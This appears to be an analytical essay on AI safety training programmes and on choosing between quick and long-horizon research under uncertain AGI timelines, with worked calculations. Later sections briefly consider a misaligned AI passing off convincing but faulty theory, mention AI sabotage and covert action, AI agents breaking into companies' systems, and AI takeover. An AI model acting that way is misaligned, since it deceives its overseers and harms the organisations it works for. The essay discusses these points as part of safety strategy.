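| Programme | Earlier length | Latest length | Reason for the change |
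|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, governance | 12 weeks part-time | 5-day version added by April 2025 | speed of AI, given for its first 5-day course |
| ARENA | 6 weeks in 2023, 4 in January 2024 | 5 weeks since September 2024 | probably cost, then new material |
| MATS, main phase | 12 weeks in summer 2026 | 10 weeks in autumn 2026, 12 in winter 2027 | a third cohort each year |
| Pivotal | no documented change | 9 weeks, plus up to 6 months | none |
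| LASR Labs | no documented change | 13 weeks | none |

Pivotal and LASR Labs, the last two in the table, are research fellowships in London.

### What becomes of the graduates

MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff, according to Berger of Coefficient Giving, who disclosed that his wife works at MATS. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and admits 4–7% of applicants.

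MATS also says that most of its alumni work in AI safety, but its figures cover different groups of people. In its 2024 survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% of respondents said they were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Kidd said in January 2026 that 80% of all 446 past fellows had permanent jobs in AI safety, then explained that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. MATS's announcement for summer 2026 applied the 80% only to people who had finished before 2025. By November 2026 MATS was claiming 75% for everyone who had finished before 2026. The lower figure does not prove that results have got worse, because the newest graduates have had the least time to find work.

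*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside analysis of the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, similarly found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. The result is preliminary, and some of the 600 were still in a fellowship. More than 10% had gone on to a second fellowship, which the analyst thought inefficient.

BlueDot is much bigger but less precise about how many of its students now work in the field. It had over 2,000 graduates from its AI safety courses at an earlier count, and now says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, with "100s" working on making AI go well. Even 900 would be less than a tenth of those trained. That is reasonable for a free 30-hour course, since many students presumably only want to understand the subject.

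These figures don't show how many graduates would have found the same work without the programme. Six participants had full-time jobs in the field waiting at the end of ARENA's summer 2026 run, but all six had received their offers before it started. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of alumni who had published said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" covers a wide range of likelihoods. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the survey's results are best read as an upper limit. In that survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them contacts and 21 with a reference from their mentor.

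There may also be too few jobs. Kidd put the growth of the AI safety field at about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40–70% a year. He said many people retrain a little and then cannot get hired, even though employers have money and want staff. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, they said they had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they preferred to hire people who needed little supervision. Faster courses will make this worse unless some graduates become able to supervise others.

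### A year of training or a doctorate

Suppose Ruth and Tom both start training in January 2027. Ruth finishes in a year and starts work in January 2028. Tom takes a five-year doctorate and starts work in January 2032. If AGI arrives in January 2030, Ruth has had two years to work on making it safe and Tom has had none. If it arrives in January 2040, she has had 12 years and he has had eight, so he would have to be 1.5 times as productive to have done as much.

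| AGI arrives in January | Ruth's working years | Tom's working years | How productive Tom must be, if Ruth is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 | 0 | he cannot catch up |
| 2033 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2035 | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 2040 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 2050 | 22 | 18 | 1.2 |

Neither Ruth nor Tom knows when AGI will arrive. If they give 2030 a one-in-four chance and 2040 a three-in-four chance, Ruth can expect 9.5 working years and Tom six, so he must be about 1.6 times as productive to match her. The chance of AGI in 2030 raises that figure only slightly, because Ruth could do just two years' work by then. The chance matters more to someone who shares Kidd's view that an early AGI would be more dangerous. If each year of work before a 2030 AGI were worth five ordinary years, Tom would have to be about 1.9 times as productive.

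The calculation assumes that Tom's doctoral research contributes nothing to AI safety. That is about right if he studies particle physics and then changes field, as some of ARENA's participants are doing, but wrong if he works on AI safety during the doctorate, as some LASR Labs alumni do. Suppose his first year produces nothing, like Ruth's, and each of the other four is worth half a year of her work. By January 2030 he would have done the equivalent of one year's work to her two, and he would need to be only 1.25 times as productive as Ruth to catch up by 2040. If those four years were worth as much as hers, he would not need to be more productive than her. So the choice of subject and supervisor may matter as much as the length of the degree.

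The calculation also assumes that Ruth finds work as soon as she finishes training. If she spends a second year applying, Tom's break-even figure for 2040 falls from 1.5 to about 1.4.

Nobody has measured how much more productive a doctorate makes someone in this field. Kidd said that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average, and he thought many people should stay in academia and take a doctorate. This is a little surprising from someone who plans around 2033, because if AGI came that January, Tom would have to be three times as productive as Ruth even if his research counted at half value. The advice makes more sense for students who are already partway through. These figures could also understate the value of a doctorate if it made Tom one of the few people who can supervise others. But Ruth would have four years' experience by the time he started, and she might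 be supervising people too.

People combine the two routes. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA in summer 2026 were already doctoral students when they started. Tom could spend a summer on a fellowship, switch his thesis to AI safety, or leave his doctorate early if AI began to advance much faster. Ruth could also start a doctorate later if AGI turned out to be distant. Rodriguez's advice at 80,000 Hours to apply for several jobs before Christmas suits someone who expects AGI within a year or two, but it would leave no time for these options.

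### People for existing agendas

The most common objection to short programmes is that they train people to carry out other people's research plans but produce few who can develop new ones. A fellow has about three months, works with a mentor who already has a research agenda, and is under strong pressure to finish something. Kidd said that fellows who leave MATS without a good piece of finished work will often not get hired, because there is so much competition. AFFINE's organisers tried to avoid this pressure by promising not to judge participants on output.

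MATS's own interviews give the objection some support. Employers mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, people who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research. MATS thought it might be more valuable for the field as a whole to produce people who set new agendas. Several employers said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Such a programme would mainly select people and would teach them very little.

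Kidd's examples of people who founded new agendas also suggest that doing so takes years of preparation. He said most of them had spent a long time on science doctorates. His exceptions were Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, and Evan Hubinger, a frequent MATS mentor. Neither has a doctorate, but both spent years at MIRI. MIRI has since closed its agent foundations team, so newcomers have one fewer place to learn that way.

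MATS can reply that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams. It counts more than 30 of these groups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Timaeus and Simplex, which Kidd considers examples of new agendas. This is good evidence that a short fellowship does not prevent original work, but weaker evidence that it teaches people to do it. Kidd said MATS's main job with the most exceptional fellows was to get out of their way. Some of the groups may also be applying existing methods rather than developing new ideas.

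Kidd believes that the field's central research ideas are still its best bets and need more people, and that a strong Iterator who gave up good work to look for a new paradigm would do harm. He wants only a few people to try unusual ideas, and expects most of them to be experienced researchers from other fields, for whom a short programme may be enough. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* could last just six weeks because it was not trying to teach its researchers mathematics. Its organisers hoped they would go on to raise money for new groups or other projects in the mathematics of alignment.

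Rapid progress in AI could weaken the case for short training. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of the coding and experiments. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who create new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. If they are right, Ruth could finish in January 2028 with skills that employers will soon stop paying for. She would do better to spend part of her year learning to choose problems and check an AI's work, which senior engineers already do much better than beginners. But these were expectations, and most of the people the organisations were hiring were still Iterators.

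A reader asked MATS how well the predictions in its 2024 report on hiring had held up. MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but had the impression that the predictions were right about the general direction. It suggested looking again in two years.

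## Whether the pivots gave up valuable long-horizon work

Ruth and Tom had to weigh the chance of an early AGI against the value of longer training, and organisations face a similar tradeoff when they choose between quick and slow work. The argument over whether the organisations chose well is mostly about a few quantities, and a small calculation shows how each one changes the answer.

### A choice between two projects

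Suppose an organisation can fund either a set of tests for today's AI models, which would be ready within a year, or a theory that would take ten years to develop. Let p be the chance that AGI comes before anyone can finish the theory. If AGI comes that soon, the tests do 4 units of good and the theory does none. If it comes later, the tests do only 1 unit, because newer models will need different tests, and the theory does 6. These figures are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

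The expected value of the tests is 4p + (1 − p), and that of the theory is 6(1 − p). The theory is worth more at p = 0.5 (3 against 2.5), but the tests are worth more at p = 0.6 (2.8 against 2.4). Setting 1 + 3p equal to 6 − 6p gives p = 5/9, so the tests are worth more whenever p is above about 56%.

A planner can reach the same threshold by comparing the loss from each mistake. Choosing the tests loses 5 units if AGI comes late, and choosing the theory loses 4 if it comes soon, so the tests are better when the odds of early AGI are above 5 to 4.

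The threshold moves a long way when the values change. Each row below changes one number and leaves the other three alone.

| Change to the example | The tests win when p is above |
|---|---|
| none | 56% |
| the tests do 8 units, not 4, if AGI comes soon | 38% |
| the tests do 3 units, not 1, if AGI comes late | 43% |
| the theory does 10 units, not 6, if AGI comes late | 69% |
| the theory does 2 units, not 0, if AGI comes soon | 71% |

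Forecasters fall on both sides of 56%. Toby Ord, who argues for planning around a wide range of dates, gives 2038 as his own median for transformative AI. His p for a ten-year theory is therefore a little under one half, which favours the theory. Ord also calculated that, early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of AGI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. The total by January 2037 is 76%, which strongly favours the tests.

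Ord applied similar reasoning to his own work. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

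### Disagreement about the date

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues with Abram Demski, a former MIRI theorist, about how likely AGI is to arrive soon. Benson-Tilsen thinks people who, like him, want to reduce existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future) put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. By Benson-Tilsen's account, Demski gave about a 50% chance that a general AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit would exist by 2029.

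Demski compared GPT-1's writing (2018) to a primary school pupil's, GPT-4's (2023) to an undergraduate's, and Claude 3 Opus's (2024) to a graduate student's. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models learn mostly from human writing, so a stop near the human level would make sense. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as he had first put it.

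Demski pointed out that AI companies had twice changed their training methods in ways that raised the limit on how good a model could become. They first trained models on people's ratings of answers, so a model could in principle give answers as good as people are able to recognise. They then used problems with checkable answers, which need no human example to copy. He expected more changes of this kind within a few years.

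Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI's success on more and more tasks shows it will soon do original work. Evolution needed an enormous search to find the methods by which human minds learn, and he thinks researchers have few ideas of comparable quality. Demski replied that AI does not need to match people at everything, because once it is good enough at AI research, it can help fix its own weaknesses, and its developers can try again after each failure.

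Later evidence favours Demski somewhat. At the time of the exchange, he found that models could explain category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a new way. His 2026 remark to AFFINE about a tipping point suggests that the models had since improved. But that remark concerned AI as an assistant, and Benson-Tilsen doubted that AI can come up with its own ideas.

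Demski also admitted that his estimate depended on whom he had talked to most recently. He expected superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen or to Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI theorist, and within ten years after talking to Kokotajlo. An organisation whose p crosses the threshold this easily should be slow to close a programme, because it can change a forecast in an afternoon but may need years to rebuild a team. Demski kept working on tiling agents while he thought AGI by 2029 was as likely as not, so he evidently did not think that a short timeline made slow theory worthless.

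### Fewer people at work if AGI is near

A common argument for quick work is that if AGI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution counts for more. Cotton-Barratt (2015) put this into a formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared work that would help if human-level AI came by 2035 with work that would help if it came between 2035 and 2085.

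He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. If so, each doubling of the total work raises the chance of solving it by about the same amount, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher-year therefore helps ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

The median estimates of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total, and that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so on these estimates extra work for an early date was about three times as valuable as extra work for a late one.

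This calculation assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that the work grows exponentially because early work attracts more. Adding 1% to the work done so far then makes the total 1% larger at every later date, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received and not on how many years remain. His colleagues' median answer was that the late problem had received three times as much, and 0.22 times 3 is 0.66. On this assumption, work for a late date was about 1.5 times as valuable as work for an early one.

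He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two results. The inputs were also very uncertain. Estimates of how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. If the figure is 1.4 instead of 10, work for a late date is more valuable even under the first assumption.

The argument from neglect therefore works well for research whose results people use once, such as a test of a current model, but less well for training people or founding a field, which are meant to produce more work later.

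### What more years would allow

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) takes up the same argument after a decade of faster progress. It defines leverage as the good an effort would do if AGI came at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

With more years, the people working on AI safety could build up much more. Forethought says that the effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would reach two to six times their 2027 level. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He and Will MacAskill started it in 2009, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. This is a selected example, since many new organisations stay small or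 close, but a three-year plan for Giving What We Can would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

Short timelines also leave little time to change anything. Forethought thinks that if automated research arrives by the end of 2027, the field will have plenty of money but too few people who can use it, because nobody can train new researchers or start large projects quickly enough. If it arrives in 2035 or 2045, however, governments and other donors will probably have noticed the danger too, so any one group will have less to add.

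Forethought then points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the surviving world goes on to be a good one, which earlier writers had mostly left out. Two of its researchers each estimated the chance of a very good future, assuming no takeover, by multiplying the chances that humanity avoids rule by a tiny group, avoids other catastrophes, gives power to people with good enough values, and then avoids serious mistakes in working out and combining what people want.

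| Automated AI research by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both researchers thought 2035 was the best date. In 2027, progress might be so sudden that a small group could seize power. By 2045, China would have a much better chance of leading, which they thought was more likely to end in rule by a few. By their estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 30–50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk then by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points.

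Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could probably do useful work even in a short time. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, when they could spend large sums well. It says people trying to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing a coup, should tentatively plan for still later dates, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

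Forethought itself says the estimates are fragile, and that the same people might have ranked the dates differently on another day. One of the published figures also looks slightly wrong, because the first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. The two sets of estimates aren't independent either, since one researcher credits the other with part of the reasoning. But the advice to funders depends mainly on how quickly good projects can absorb money, and not much on these figures. Coefficient Giving's difficulty in finding staff and founders is evidence that absorbing money takes time.

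### Correcting a mistake about the date

Planners who prepare for an early AGI still have years to change course if it comes late, but those who prepare for a late AGI have none if it comes early. This seems to favour quick work even when an early AGI is not very likely.

Suppose the organisation spends five years on tests and then, if AGI still looks distant, starts the theory. If the late start cuts the theory's value from 6 to 4, this plan does 4 units of good when AGI comes soon and 1 + 4 = 5 when it comes late. It does more good on average than starting the theory at once whenever p, the probability that AGI comes soon, is above 20%. If the late start cuts the theory's value to 1, the threshold rises to 50%. So the argument depends heavily on how much value the theory loses by starting late.

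Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave a reason to think that delay does little harm, or even helps. People judge distant problems badly, and may study the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or do work that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. His argument counts against slow theory as well as quick tests, so he recommended spending the next decade mainly on setting direction, improving skills and attracting people. That year, a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so there seemed to be plenty of time.

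Some work has to be done in sequence, however. If a theory needs five discoveries and each depends on the last, a funder who waits ten years can't make up the time by hiring five times as many theorists. Ord was less certain of this consideration than of any other in his essay. The business examples he knew suggested starting such work only a couple of years ahead. Research that needs new concepts probably takes longer than that, but nobody has shown how much longer.

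A second reason for doubt is that the switch might never happen. Forethought thinks work for an early date builds a research community that can later take up other problems. One reader of Ord's argument for broad timelines, who put even odds on AI fully automating AI research within five years, agreed that work for early dates carries over fairly well to late ones, and better than the reverse. This is plausible for engineers and policy researchers but less so for theorists, because some who lose their funding, as MIRI's did, will take other jobs and not come back.

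Predicting AGI too early can also damage credibility. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that work aimed at an early AGI might look silly if AGI didn't arrive by then, making it harder to win attention for the later danger. Ord now has the same worry about 2027, because many people took the AI 2027 scenario as a firm prediction. If this worry is right, choosing quick work makes slow work harder to fund later.

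### Whether AI will finish the theory

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disputes the original example's assumption that the theory has no value if AGI comes soon. AI systems capable of research may exist for some months or years before the dangerous period is over, and people will have to choose what these systems work on. A half-finished theory lets them tell the AI which questions to pursue and why, so they rely less on its own judgment about what matters. Nesov thought this favoured agent foundations and decision theory, the study of how to choose well, over interpretability, which could have uses soon anyway.

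Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter who disagreed with Nesov, guessed that short timelines make slow research about a tenth as useful. In the example, unfinished theory would then do 0.6 units of good if AGI came soon, and the threshold would rise from 56% to about 60%, so his guess slightly weakens the case for quick work. He meant it as a criticism of spending time on theory, because he thought those hours would do more good on safety tests or policy. The example already allows for this by giving the tests a value of 4.

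He also suspected that theorists like Nesov's argument because it lets them carry on as before, and he thought bad theory could mislead AI researchers. That warning is fair, but it applies to any unfinished work people give to an AI, including unfinished tests.

Another commenter, Nikola Jurkovic, thought the leaders of AI companies would decide what their AI researchers did and wouldn't use a theory they didn't respect, so theorists ought to put more effort into winning credibility. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that several companies sold access to models of similar quality, so an outsider could use one of those. Thane Ruthenis, another reader, expected companies to stop selling their best models, or to sell them only to large customers, once the models became dangerous enough to damage the companies' reputations.

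Ruthenis's concern looks better founded now than it did in April 2025. A year later, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Theorists who want to use the strongest AI may therefore need contacts inside a company. Delays in getting access also matter more, because if AI speeds up its own development, a model three months old could be far behind the best one.

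The argument also assumes that AI systems will do the research honestly. Several readers objected that alignment research has yet to secure this. A model with bad aims could produce a convincing but faulty theory, and few people could tell. Nesov's proposal still has some merit here, since people who have worked on a problem for years are better at spotting a bad answer than people who first encounter the problem in an AI's report. Jurkovic thought companies might want such experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents.

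An AI that can finish theoretical research can also start it, which weakens the case for beginning now. If a model in 2030 could do in a month what five theorists did between 2026 and 2030, their head start would save one month. ARIA reasoned in roughly this way when it cancelled its £18 million grant. The work worth starting early is work that AI can't speed up, such as choosing the right question. One commenter on Nesov's post compared this to research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for decades and no machine can collect the data faster.

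### Why a mixture is better for the field

The example so far has considered one organisation in isolation. Now suppose that the field has 100 equal teams, and that an extra team does less good the more teams already do the same kind of work. Following Cotton-Barratt, we can estimate the value of an extra team by dividing each kind of work's expected value by the number of teams doing it. The best split is the one where moving a team in either direction would gain nothing.

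At p = 0.5, the tests are worth 2.5 and the theory 3, so a field of 100 teams should put about 45 on tests and 55 on theory. At p = 0.6, the values are 2.8 and 2.4, and the split should be about 54 to 46. This change in p moves only nine teams, though it made a lone organisation drop theory altogether.

Each team can still specialise, since a theorist can't usefully spend half of every day on chatbot tests and an organisation that tries to do everything tends to do it badly. But each team needs to know what the others are doing. Suppose that 90 teams already work on tests and 10 on theory. If the probability that AGI is close is 60%, another theory team adds nearly eight times as much as another testing team, and theory remains the better choice until that probability reaches about 93%. A person who is fairly sure AGI is close can therefore have good reason to work on something that helps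 only if it isn't.

If every organisation reads the same forecasts and chooses as if it were alone, they would all cross the 56% threshold in the same month and leave nobody working on theory. Funders can prevent this by looking at the whole field. AI safety has one very large funder, Coefficient Giving, so the mix of work depends a good deal on whether its staff deliberately keep some long-horizon work going.

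The first of two good objections to this calculation is that it leaves out future teams. If AGI comes late, many more people may join the ten theory teams over the years. If 90 did, and their work were as good as early work, one more theory team today would add less than one more testing team would at p = 0.6. The result again depends on whether people who join later can make up for lost time.

The second is that returns don't always diminish from the start. Three theorists who criticise each other's proofs may achieve more than three times what one could do alone, and a line of research below a certain size may produce nothing. A field that keeps one person on each of ten slow problems could look diversified and still get very little from that work. Work on tiling, which depends mainly on Demski, may be close to that minimum size.

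### Whether the field kept a mixture

In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen asked for a mixture of work on what would save humanity if AGI came within ten years and what would save it if AGI came in 20 or 50. Ord thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for early AGI, but that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing. One of his readers thought the opposite, that much research on problems other than alignment tacitly assumes AGI is far off and doesn't consider how to solve those problems if it comes soon.

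The evidence is mixed. MIRI stopped funding agent foundations, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of complete understanding. But Leo Gao's group at OpenAI still pursues that goal, and Coefficient Giving and ARIA have both put more money into long-horizon work. Work on several kinds of theory continues, though in small groups.

In April, *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, looked back at the field's plan of two years before. The writer had helped to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. By this account, the plan in 2024 had three steps:

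1. Win time, mainly by persuading AI companies to promise that they would pause if their models became too dangerous.
2. Build AI that could double or triple the speed of research, and find ways to keep it under control, even if those ways would fail on stronger systems.
3. Use that AI during the time won to solve the remaining technical and policy problems.

The plan assumed that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment on their own. Slow research had a modest role in it. Researchers would map out approaches that were not yet feasible, such as reverse-engineering a whole model, so that they could later put large amounts of AI labour into them. Nesov made much the same argument a year later and extended it to agent foundations.

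The writer says the field largely carried out the plan but that much of it went wrong. The companies' promises proved weak, politics turned against safety rules, and some of the ambitious technical research had not paid off. The writer also thought so much of the field's talent had gone into Anthropic that the field had little independent existence left. A reader called that an exaggeration and pointed to the many AI safety groups elsewhere. Another commenter said the plan had belonged to people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, rather than to the whole field, and that others had worked to keep different plans alive. If so, the field was more mixed than the series suggests, though more because people disagreed than because anyone planned it that way.

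A lack of useful results by early 2026 is weak evidence against work that needs ten years. It is stronger evidence against projects whose leaders promised progress sooner, but the series does not separate these two kinds of work.

*Have we already lost?* answered no, partly because, as its third part explained, quick methods had lasted longer than some people expected. It said that current models were bad at acting covertly and that nobody had seen one deliberately sabotage its developer's work. This makes the tests in the example more valuable. The evidence looks weaker since AI agents broke into companies' computer systems in the summer, although the methods may still work on most of what the models do.

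By the writer's account, the third step received the least effort, and many people hoped to improvise. The plan assumed that researchers could state the open problems clearly enough for an AI to work on them. Theorists are most likely to be able to write such statements, and two or three years of their work could be enough to improve one. Some of the work MIRI classed as too slow might therefore have been useful sooner if its theorists had aimed to write down the questions for someone else to answer.
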